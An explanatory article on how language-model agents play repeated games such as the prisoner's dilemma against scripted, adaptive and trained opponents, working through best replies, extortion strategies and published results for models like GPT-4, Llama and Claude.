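# How language-model agents play against different opponents: cooperation, competition and exploitation

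## The games, the opponents and the measures

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. It becomes an LLM agent when another program describes a situation to it in words and carries out its answer as an action, such as accepting an offer, raising a price, cooperating or defecting. Researchers study how these agents behave toward others with different interests by having them play small games with exact rules, which economists devised long ago to study people. Researchers call the other player the opponent, even in games where both sides can gain by working together. The opponent may be a few lines of code, another LLM, or a program trained solely to beat the model being tested.

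The question matters in practice because agents now act for people who have never met. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, points to a shopping assistant from the search company Perplexity that completes purchases, and to new marketplaces with AI agents on both sides of a deal. Agents also share systems that nobody designed for them. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, describe how crawlers competing to download training data overloaded small code-hosting sites and accidentally knocked some offline. Yet developers still build and test AI systems in isolation, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complained in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

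### How an experiment runs

The usual procedure goes back to *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played two-player games of ten rounds. A program writes the payoffs as rules in plain sentences, adds the record of past rounds, and asks for the next choice. It takes the model's answer as its move, gets the opponent's move, calculates both scores, adds the round to the record and sends the longer prompt. In this set-up the model does not change between rounds and has no memory from one call to the next, so everything it can use about its opponent is in the prompt.

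Later studies keep this loop but vary the details, some of which matter. Akata and colleagues labelled the two options F and J, because words like "cooperate" might steer the answer. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, drawing one of six letter pairs for each trial and shuffling the order of the options every round. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, kept loaded words such as "cooperate", showed the model only the last ten rounds, and asked it to reason step by step before a final line with its choice. The template in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives the model a considerable hint by listing tit-for-tat and "always defect" as patterns to look for.

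Prompts also differ in the information they include about when the game ends. Affonso's prompt includes the number of rounds. No one can retaliate after the last round, so a purely self-interested player defects in it. That player then has no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' prompt, each round has a 70% chance of being followed by another, so retaliation remains possible and a self-interested player has some reason to cooperate.

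The most common game is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The scores below list the model's points first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Model defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the opponent does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

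Suppose the opponent is tit-for-tat, a script that cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move. In round 1 the prompt contains no history. The model answers "cooperate", the script cooperates too, and each scores 3. In round 2 the prompt contains one line of history. The model answers "defect" while the script copies its cooperation from round 1, so the model scores 5 and the script 0. In round 3 the model cooperates again, but the script copies its defection, so the model scores 0 and the script 5. Both players end with 8 points, whereas three rounds of mutual cooperation would have given them 9 each. By defecting, the model gained 2 points in round 2 but lost 3 in round 3.

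### Three families of games

The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all do so. Social dilemmas can also involve larger groups. In Affonso's commons game, each player can take up to 50 units from a stock of 100, but if the total taken passes 70, the stock collapses and nobody gets anything.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses a simple version of hide-and-seek in which both players pick one of two options. The seeker scores +1 if the picks match and −1 if they differ, and the hider scores the opposite. A player loses points here through any habit the opponent can predict, whereas a habit of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma may be what the other side needs to cooperate as well.

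Bargaining games lie in between, since both sides want a deal but disagree about its terms. The simplest is the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of 100 tokens and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. More complex versions let the players talk. In Trust-and-Split, designed by Piche and colleagues, a private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines whether a player values each coin at 10 or at 1. Each player sends one message, which may be false, and then both propose a division. The pair earns most if both tell the truth and let the player who values the coins more take them all, expecting the roles to even out over the rounds. The game is therefore a social dilemma as well as a bargaining game, and many games in this literature also belong to more than one family. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, a survey by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), also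 lists auctions and price-setting, which are closer to real markets.

### The opponents

A fixed opponent follows one rule for the whole game. The rule may react to the model's moves, as tit-for-tat does, but it never changes. Most fixed opponents are simple scripts, and six of them recur:

- **Always cooperate** and **always defect** ignore the history altogether.
- **Random** cooperates with probability one half each round.
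- **Tit-for-tat** cooperates first, then copies the other player's previous move.
- **Grim trigger** cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever.
- **Win-stay lose-shift**, also known as Pavlov, cooperates first, repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3, and switches after scoring 1 or 0.

Researchers add variants as they need them. Affonso used 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma, including a generous tit-for-tat that does not retaliate against one defection in ten. Scripts give researchers control over the opponent. Every model faces the same rule, so differences in play come from the models.

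An adaptive opponent keeps an estimate of the other player's strategy and revises it during the game. Tit-for-tat also reacts to the other player's moves, but it keeps no such estimate. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, included an adaptive opponent called "Bayesian" in their tournaments. It assigns probabilities to four strategies (tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate, always defect), updates them after every move by Bayes' theorem, and plays the best response to the most likely one, meaning the strategy that earns the most against it. If such a player starts with a probability of one quarter on each strategy, one cooperative move by the other side rules out "always defect" and leaves one third on each of the others. If the player then defects and the other side defects in the next round, that rules out "always cooperate" too. To distinguish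 tit-for-tat from grim trigger, the player has to cooperate again and see whether the other side returns to cooperating.

The most demanding opponent is the trained best-response opponent, which learns through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to earn as much as possible against one particular player. Piche and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in this way to play Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After roughly 50 training steps, the small model began to earn at the larger one's expense, and the gap kept widening. Training can find weaknesses that a scripted opponent would miss because its designer did not think to test for them.

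An LLM opponent does not fit neatly into any of these classes. Its trained weights stay fixed during the game, but its play may shift as the record of the game grows. Researchers call a game between two copies of one model self-play and a game between different models cross-play.

### Why the choice of opponent decides what an experiment can reveal

Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift all cooperate throughout against a model that cooperates in every round. A researcher could not tell the four apart from the record, or learn how the model handles betrayal. If the model instead alternates between cooperating and defecting (C, D, C, D, C), each of the five rules without a random element gives a different sequence of replies.

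| Script | Its moves against C, D, C, D, C |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C, C, C, C, C |
| Always defect | D, D, D, D, D |
| Tit-for-tat | C, C, D, C, D |
| Grim trigger | C, C, D, D, D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C, C, D, D, C |

When a model defects to test its opponent, the result depends on the opponent's strategy. In one thirty-round game reported by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B cooperated with an always-cooperator for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. At the standard payoffs, the model would score 136 points and its opponent 21, compared with 90 each if both had cooperated throughout. Against grim trigger, which defects permanently after its opponent's first defection, the first seven rounds would have looked the same, but the model would have finished with 48 points. Testing a model only against an always-cooperator therefore shows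 whether it exploits a partner that never retaliates, but shows little about whether it can maintain cooperation with one that does.

The choice of opponent can also change how large another factor's effect appears. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, rewrote the description of a player's character in a different format, meaning to keep its content the same, and measured how much this changed cooperation over ten rounds. Against four scripted opponents, the rewrite shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 percentage points on average. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the shift was 75 points, from 98% to 23%. Two reacting players do not always magnify a small difference in this way, since for DeepSeek-V3.2 the effect was somewhat smaller between two agents than against the scripts.

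Model rankings also vary from game to game. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, matched ten open-weight models against one another in five games. Llama 3.3 70B earned the most in a game where two firms choose how much to produce, but came second from last in Chicken, where two players each choose whether to give way and collide if neither does. An average score for "strategic ability" across such games would mostly reflect which games and opponents the researcher had picked. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) makes a related objection, that the fixed settings in earlier tests of bargaining and persuasion provide little evidence of whether an agent would change its strategy for an adaptive opponent.

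### What researchers count

The commonest measure is the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which the model cooperates. The joint cooperation rate is the share in which both players do. Two further measures look at how the model answers the opponent's last move:

- reciprocation rate = P(model cooperates in round *t*, given that the opponent cooperated in round *t* − 1)
- forgiveness rate = P(model cooperates in round *t*, given that the opponent defected in round *t* − 1)

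In the three-round game against tit-for-tat, the model's cooperation rate was two thirds and the joint cooperation rate was one third. The opponent cooperated in rounds 1 and 2, and the model responded by defecting in round 2 and cooperating in round 3, so its reciprocation rate was one half. Its forgiveness rate is undefined because the opponent defected only in the last round. Undefined rates are common in short games, which is one reason researchers pool results from many games.

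The conditional rates show differences that the overall cooperation rate does not. In Affonso's data, GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash cooperated almost equally often, in 50.3% and 49.4% of cases. But GPT-4o Mini cooperated after 18.3% of the opponent's defections and Qwen 3.5 Flash after only 7.4%, so a player that occasionally defects would do better against GPT-4o Mini.

The plain cooperation rate also depends on a model's opponents, since a strict reciprocator paired with defectors will mostly defect. In Affonso's headline contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%, but they faced different opponents. Opus 4.6 played only against scripts, with one trial per pairing, while GPT-5 Nano also played against itself and 15 other models. This difference probably explains little of the gap, because after an opponent cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time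 and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

Whether a high cooperation rate is good or bad for a player depends on the opponent. A model that cooperates in all ten rounds of a game earns 30 points against tit-for-tat, and so does its opponent. If the opponent always defects, the model earns nothing and the opponent earns 50. The cooperation rate is 100% in both games, but the first is successful reciprocity and the second is exploitation, meaning that one player earns more at the other's expense by using a pattern in how the other acts. Piche and colleagues found a similar result with models trained to cooperate in Trust-and-Split. These models earned 49.9 points per round with each other, close to the maximum, but only 17.5 against trained defectors, which earned 50.6.

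One needs the payoffs to tell the two cases apart. Own payoff is what the model earns, and joint payoff is the sum for both players. In the thirty-round game against the always-cooperator, the model's defections raised its own payoff from 90 to 136 and lowered the joint payoff from 180 to 157. Whether that counts as good play depends on what the experimenter wanted, and prompts are often vague about this. Tirapongprasert and colleagues asked for the action that "best serves your long-run interest", which makes defection the right answer here.

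A model's own payoff is imperfect evidence that it understands its opponent, because it can earn well without that understanding. Against the random script, the DeepSeek model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied identified its opponent correctly only 26% of the time, yet put an average probability of 87% on the best move. That move was to defect, which the model tended to do anyway when it was unclear which opponent it faced. Xie and colleagues therefore score a model's predictions of the opponent separately from its winnings.

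Joint payoff counts only the players, so it misses harm to anyone else. Two sellers who cooperate to keep prices high do well on this measure, but their customers pay more. Hammond and colleagues class this as collusion, which they treat as a separate failure from conflict and miscoordination.

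## What theory says is the best reply to each kind of opponent

A player who knows the opponent's rule can calculate the best response exactly. That response differs a good deal between opponents, and a researcher needs to know it to judge whether a model that defected in round ten played well.

### Ten rounds against a known script

Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as before, and the player knows that the game lasts ten rounds.

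| Opponent | Best reply | Score | Score for cooperating throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect every round | 50 | 30 |
| Always defect | Defect every round | 10 | 0 |
| Random | Defect every round | 30 on average | 15 on average |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 30 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 30 |

Always cooperate, always defect and random ignore the other player's moves, so each round stands alone and defecting earns more in it.

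Against tit-for-tat, the best reply is to cooperate until round ten and then defect. Changing one earlier defection to cooperation, with the rest of the plan unchanged, loses the player 2 points in that round if it cooperated in the round before, or 1 point if it defected. But tit-for-tat then cooperates in the next round instead of defecting, which gains the player 3 points if it cooperates in that round (3 instead of 0) or 4 if it defects (5 instead of 1). The change therefore always gains at least a point overall. Against grim trigger, a player who first defects in round *k* and keeps defecting ends with 2*k* + 12 points, so it also does best by waiting until round ten to defect.

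A model in an experiment usually has to work out which script it faces, and until somebody defects, several of them look alike. A player can test the opponent by defecting in round 1 and cooperating in round 2, then seeing whether the opponent's second move is a retaliation. After this test, the player can still finish with 31 points against tit-for-tat, one short of the best possible score, and with 48 instead of 32 against an always-cooperator. Against grim trigger, though, the same test leaves only 13 points. The right opening therefore depends on which opponents the player thinks are likely, and there may be no opening that suits them all. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that performed well across the different settings.

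### Backward induction

Defecting only in round ten works against tit-for-tat because tit-for-tat still cooperates in that round. If the opponent instead copies for nine rounds and defects in the tenth regardless, the best reply is to defect from round nine, which earns 24 + 5 + 1 = 30 points, compared with 28 for waiting until round ten. An opponent that foresees this will also defect from round nine, which makes it best to defect from round eight, and so on back to round one. This argument is called backward induction. Two players who both follow it, and expect each other to, defect in every round and earn 10 points each.

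Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, point out that defecting in a known final round is optimal whatever a player believes about the other side. In a ten-round game, the argument for defecting in every earlier round depends on such beliefs. In round nine, the player must believe that the other side will defect in round ten. In round eight, the player must also believe that the other side expects the same of its opponent, and so on, up to nine layers of belief in round one. Against a script that keeps copying the player's previous move, a player who follows this argument and defects throughout earns 14 points instead of a possible 32.

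Backward induction no longer justifies defecting in every round if there is even a small chance that the opponent will reciprocate cooperation. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat with probability *q* and otherwise always defects. A player can cooperate in round one, then defect for the rest of the game if the opponent defected, or keep cooperating through round nine and defect in round ten if it did not. Compared with defecting throughout, this plan gains 18 points against tit-for-tat and loses 1 against the always-defector, so it is better on average when 18*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1/19. A model that cooperates early in a ten-round game may therefore be reasoning correctly, but one that cooperates in round ten is giving up points, which is a mistake if its only goal is to score them.

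### When another round is always possible

If each round leads to another with probability δ, no round is known to be the last. A point in the next round is then worth δ points now, a point in the round after that δ², and so on. Against grim trigger the two plans worth comparing are:

- cooperate throughout: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- defect throughout: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

The second plan keeps defecting because there is nothing to gain from cooperating with grim trigger once it has started to defect. Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ gives 3 for cooperating and 5 − 4δ for defecting. Cooperation is therefore a best response when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

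Tit-for-tat is easier to exploit than grim trigger because it forgives. A player can defect once, cooperate in the next round while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then resume mutual cooperation. Over those two rounds, this earns 5 + 0, while steady cooperation earns 3 + 3δ, so cooperation is at least as good when δ ≥ 2/3. The threshold for deterring permanent defection is again only 1/2, so full cooperation is a best reply to tit-for-tat when δ ≥ 2/3. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, proved that grim trigger can make full cooperation the best reply whenever any other strategy that looks back only one round can.

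With the payoffs used here and the 70% chance of another round in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' prompt, cooperating with tit-for-tat earns 5.1 points and the one-off detour earns 5. A model that took the detour would be making a mistake, but it would lose only 0.1 points.

At these payoffs, the best reply to win-stay lose-shift is to always defect, however long the game is likely to last. A player who does this earns 5, then 1, then 5 again, because win-stay lose-shift switches back to cooperation after each round of mutual defection. Each pair of rounds is worth 5 + δ, against 3 + 3δ for cooperating, and 5 + δ is larger for every δ below 1.

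Cooperation is only one of the possible equilibrium outcomes in open-ended games. The best reply to an always-defector is still to defect, whatever δ is. Under the folk theorem, almost any division of the gains can be stable if δ is high enough, provided each side gets at least what it could secure alone. Theory is a much firmer guide to the best reply to a given opponent than to which opponents to expect.

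### Strategies as five probabilities

Most of the scripts so far are memory-one strategies, whose next move depends only on the outcome of the previous round. Five numbers describe such a strategy completely: the probability of cooperating in the opening round and the probabilities of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. In the table, the strategy's own move comes first, so CD means it cooperated and the opponent defected.

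| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Forgiver defects only when the opponent has just taken advantage of it. Researchers can use the notation to ask a language model the same five questions and compare its answers with strategies theorists have studied for decades, as Pal and colleagues did.

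In an endlessly repeated game, a longer memory gives a player no advantage over a memory-one opponent whose strategy it already knows. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showing that for any long-memory strategy, some short-memory strategy gives the memory-one opponent exactly the same score. A long record can still help a player work out which strategy it faces.

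Hilbe and colleagues used the notation to define two classes of strategy by what they guarantee. A **partner** never defects first, and an opponent can average 3 or more points a round against it only if the partner also averages 3. Full cooperation is therefore the best reply to a partner, as *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) also stresses. A **rival**, which Hilbe and colleagues call a competitive strategy, never earns less than its opponent.

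Whether a strategy is a partner depends on δ and on the payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues showed that a memory-one strategy that never defects first can be checked by testing it against just two exploiters, one that always defects and one that defects, returns to cooperation and then defects again. At the standard payoffs, grim trigger is a partner when δ is above 1/2, and tit-for-tat is a partner when δ is above 2/3. Win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver are not partners at any δ below 1, because an always-defector gets alternating payoffs of 5 and 1 against both, starting with 5.

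A memory-one rival must open with defection, keep defecting after mutual defection, and not return to cooperation too readily after a round in which only one side cooperated. Two such rivals therefore always defect against each other. Tit-for-tat is not a rival, because an always-defector gets 5 points ahead of it in the first round and stays ahead. For the same reason, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival when the game has a finite expected length. In an endless game, one early loss no longer affects the average payoff, and *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) studies longer-memory strategies that are both in this setting.

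### Extortion and generosity

Press and Dyson's more surprising discovery was that a memory-one player can fix the relation between the two scores by itself. Call the points a player averages above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, its surplus. An extortionate strategy holds its own surplus at a set multiple of the opponent's. Press and Dyson give an example with a multiple of three:

| Last round (extortioner's move first) | Own surplus minus three times the other's | Chance of cooperating next |
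|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 22/26 |
| CD | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 13/26 |
| DC | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, any player switches from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, give or take one. The extortioner switches to defection after 4/26 of the CC rounds and 13/26 of the CD rounds, and back to cooperation after 7/26 of the DC rounds. For the switches to balance, 4 times the number of CC rounds plus 13 times the number of CD rounds must equal 7 times the number of DC rounds. The middle column therefore sums to zero over the whole game, so the extortioner's surplus is three times the opponent's, whatever strategy the opponent uses.

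An opponent that always cooperates averages 1.91 points a round against this strategy, while the extortioner averages 3.73. If the opponent always defects, both get 1. Tit-for-tat also gets no more than 1, because it keeps the two scores equal in the long run, and the extortioner's points above 1 can equal the opponent's while also being three times as many only if both have none. So the best reply to a fixed extortioner is to cooperate every time and accept the lower score. The extortioner is limited in how large a multiple it can demand, because the opponent's gain from cooperating shrinks towards zero as the multiple grows.

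Generous strategies, all of which are partners, instead ensure that any shortfall from 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, is larger for them than for the opponent. Hilbe and colleagues give an extortionate and a generous strategy for δ = 0.8 that differ only in their opening move. Both cooperate with probability 1 after CC, 0.125 after CD, 0.75 after DC and 0 after DD. The extortioner opens with defection and gets twice the opponent's surplus, while the generous player opens with cooperation and has twice the opponent's shortfall. An always-defector beats the generous player, averaging 1.89 points a round to 0.78, but would have averaged 3 by cooperating.

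Replies to Press and Dyson focused on what happens when successful strategies spread through a population. The basic objection, made in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), is that a strategy that spreads will increasingly meet copies of itself, and two extortioners hold each other to a surplus of zero. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) reached a similar conclusion, except for extortioners that can recognise one another. Stewart and Plotkin then showed in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) that generous strategies can displace the uncooperative members of Press and Dyson's class in all but the smallest populations.

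People do not give extortioners their best response. Hilbe and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played against extortionate and generous programs. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents in every game, but the generous programs earned more on average because people grew more cooperative over time only with a generous partner. When an LLM agent refuses an extortioner, a researcher can't tell from the refusal alone whether the agent is copying a human habit or has failed to work out the best reply.

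### Zero-sum games and the price of safety

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the Nash equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time, which averages zero against any opponent. *Student of Games* (2021) describes equilibrium play in two-player zero-sum games as a perfect defence, since it does not lose on average even to an opponent that knows the strategy and plays the best reply to it. This guarantee is much less useful in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects earns at least 1 point a round but gives up any chance of earning 3 a round through mutual cooperation.

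Safe play gives up possible gains in rock-paper-scissors too. Suppose the opponent chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25, so paper is the best response. But a player who always plays paper loses every round to an opponent who switches to scissors. The strategy's exploitability, the most an opponent can gain beyond the equilibrium payoff, is one point a round.

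There is ground in between:

| Rock, paper, scissors | Average against the rock-heavy player | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0 | +0.25 | −1 |

The middle strategy gives up a third of the gain and removes two thirds of the risk. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) cites work on other games in which players also made themselves much less exploitable while giving up only a little of their gain against a weak opponent. How far a player should go in exploiting an opponent depends on how confident it is in its prediction of what that opponent will do. Suppose the opponent either keeps favouring rock or has already switched to the most damaging reply. Always playing paper then avoids an average loss only if the first case is at least 80% likely, while the middle strategy needs a probability of only two thirds.

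A stricter approach is to exploit an opponent only as far as the guarantee still holds. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define safe exploitation as profiting from an opponent's mistakes while still securing at least the value of the game, the average payoff that equilibrium play guarantees. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) summarises 2015 work by Ganzfried and Sandholm, which lets the player take risks within an allowance that depends on the match so far. In poker, an opponent's blunders can add to this allowance, because a player profits from them just by playing the equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, every choice averages zero against the equilibrium strategy of playing each move with equal probability, so a player who stays safe never builds up an allowance.

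### Opponents that learn

All these calculations assume that the opponent's rule is fixed. If the opponent learns, a move also changes the rule the player will face later, so the best reply to the current rule may lead the opponent to adopt one that is worse for the player. For example, if an opponent that favors rock learns to answer paper with scissors, each round the player loses this way cancels the average gain from four rounds of playing paper against the old rule.

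A player can also benefit from its opponent's learning. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a multiple of five against an opponent that kept adjusting its strategy in small steps to raise its own score. Each step that raised the opponent's score raised the extortioner's by more, and in all ten runs they plotted, the extortioner ended up averaging 3.94 points and the opponent about 1.59. Hilbe and colleagues note that when both sides adapt, the slower one has the advantage, because its slowness works as a commitment that the faster side must adjust to. Researchers have since built algorithms that steer how an opponent learns.

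An opponent that recognises that the extortioner may also be able to learn can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which turning down a bad offer hurts both sides but may bring a better one. Against the extortioner with a multiple of three, ten rounds of mutual defection leave the opponent about 9 points worse off than giving in. If the extortioner then settles for mutual cooperation at 3 points each, the opponent makes up the loss within nine rounds. If the extortioner is a script, it will never settle and the opponent won't recover the loss this way.

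## Experiments with scripted opponents in social dilemmas

When the opponent is a script, a researcher can work out the best available score and compare the model's score with it. The main studies mostly assessed how cooperative, forgiving or human the model looked instead. Several of their conclusions change when the model is judged by its score.

### GPT-4 after a single defection

The best-known early result comes from Akata and colleagues, who extended their 2023 preprint for publication in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, adding Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B to the GPT models. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the other player 0. One scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, scored 0, and then defected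 in all nine remaining rounds. It mostly behaved the same way when the researchers relabelled or reordered the options or changed the cover story, although it cooperated more in two of the versions that paid in coins.

Akata and colleagues called this play unforgiving, but it earned GPT-4 90 points to the script's 10. Forgiving the script at once would have earned GPT-4 72. The script never retaliates, so GPT-4 had no reason to return to cooperation. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the script would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which is the best reply and earns 95.

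GPT-4 did not consistently try to maximize its points, though. Against a script that always cooperated, it cooperated in all ten rounds and scored 80 of a possible 100 points. Grim trigger describes its play in both games better than selfishness does. Unlike a player working out its best reply, GPT-4 also played the last round like any other and did not respond when the researchers varied the chance of a further round.

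In the preprint, GPT-4 began cooperating again in round three when Akata and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. People also forgive more readily when they know that a defection may have been an accident.

GPT-4's inflexibility lowered its score in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to attend the same event but prefer different ones. If they choose the same event, the player who prefers it earns 10 points and the other earns 7. Otherwise both get nothing. People often settle into taking turns, so one scripted opponent alternated between the two events. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it matched the script in half the rounds and earned 50 points, instead of the 85 it would have earned by alternating too.

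GPT-4 had noticed the script's pattern but did not use it to choose its own moves. When asked to predict the script's next move, it was right from round five onward as a player and from round three as an outside observer. When it had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it took turns from round five, matching the script in 80% of rounds.

In a test of the same prompt with 195 people, each person played ten rounds of each game without knowing whether their partner was human. In the Battle of the Sexes, people paired with the predict-first version of GPT-4 scored about 0.74 points more on average than those paired with the ordinary version. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two sides cooperated slightly more often, but people's scores did not measurably change. This difference makes sense because predicting a partner's move helps a player match it, but a player who correctly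 predicts cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma still earns more that round by defecting.

### Partners that defect at random

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) used an opponent that cooperated with a fixed probability in every round, instead of one that defected only once. They varied this probability from 0 to 1 between games. Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo each played 100 games of 100 rounds at each probability. The researchers also asked the models about the rules, the history and the score. Llama 2 did badly on the running totals until they were added to the prompt.

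In long games against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 switched to defection within about ten rounds. But when the prompt contained the full history, it soon began cooperating again, and after round 50 it cooperated every time. A ten-round game would have missed this weakness. With only the last ten rounds in the prompt, Llama 2 kept defecting, so Fontana and colleagues used that window for the rest of the study.

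Llama 2 mostly defected against hostile opponents and shifted to cooperation once the opponent cooperated in more than about two thirds of rounds. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually, cooperating 20–40% of the time even with opponents that usually defected. Llama 3 cooperated in nearly all rounds with the opponent that never defected, but in fewer than 30% of rounds with every other opponent.

Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 3 as exploitative and the other two as more cooperative than people. Their human benchmark comes from earlier experiments in which people faced different opponents. The opponents' moves here also don't depend on the model's, so cooperating can't lead them to cooperate more. Llama 3 played best of the three when judged by points. At the standard payoffs, defecting against a partner that cooperates 90% of the time earns 4.6 points a round, while cooperating earns 2.7.

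Llama 3 was not a calculating exploiter either, since it cooperated with the partner it could have exploited most, one that never defected. Its play fits grim trigger, as GPT-4's does. When Fontana and colleagues compared the models' moves with known strategies, grim trigger was the closest fit for Llama 3 at every level of hostility. A grim-trigger player keeps cooperating with a partner that never defects. Against a partner that cooperates 90% of the time, it meets its first defection after ten rounds on average and defects for the remaining ninety, so it cooperates about 10% of the time.

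### Twenty-five models

These experiments used models from 2022 to 2024. Affonso's study of April 2026 tested 25 newer models from seven developers. Ten of its 38 games measure cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games (in which players pay into a shared pot), and three other group dilemmas. The rates below are percentages pooled across all ten games.

| Model | Cooperation overall | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | In round ten |
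|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | not listed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | not listed |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

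Models with similar values in the first column differ in the last. A player who only wants points should defect in round ten, the announced last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds and in no tenth rounds. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47.1% to 1.5%, but Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 55.6% of ninth rounds and 56.9% of tenth rounds.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as an end in itself, though he allows that they may just not apply backward induction. The abstract reports 57% cooperation in the final round for Anthropic's frontier models, but that describes only three of the four. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 60.9% to 32.2%. At the standard payoffs, a player who cooperates in the last round also gives up only 1 or 2 points. Two versions of the game raised the reward for betraying a cooperator from 5 points to 6 or 7, but the last-round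 figures pool all the cooperation games, so they do not show whether the models still cooperated at the end when betrayal earned more.

Affonso also classifies the models by how they respond to the opponent's last move. Opus 4.6 is a "strict reciprocator", close to tit-for-tat, while the Gemini 3 models are "grudge-holders", close to grim trigger, because they almost never cooperate right after a defection. But tit-for-tat never does so either, and it differs from grim trigger only once the opponent has gone back to cooperating. Neither of Affonso's two rates isolates that case. The study's table also lists GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator, although its rates of 72.2% and 1.5% meet the study's definition of a grudge-holder.

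### What an opponent could earn

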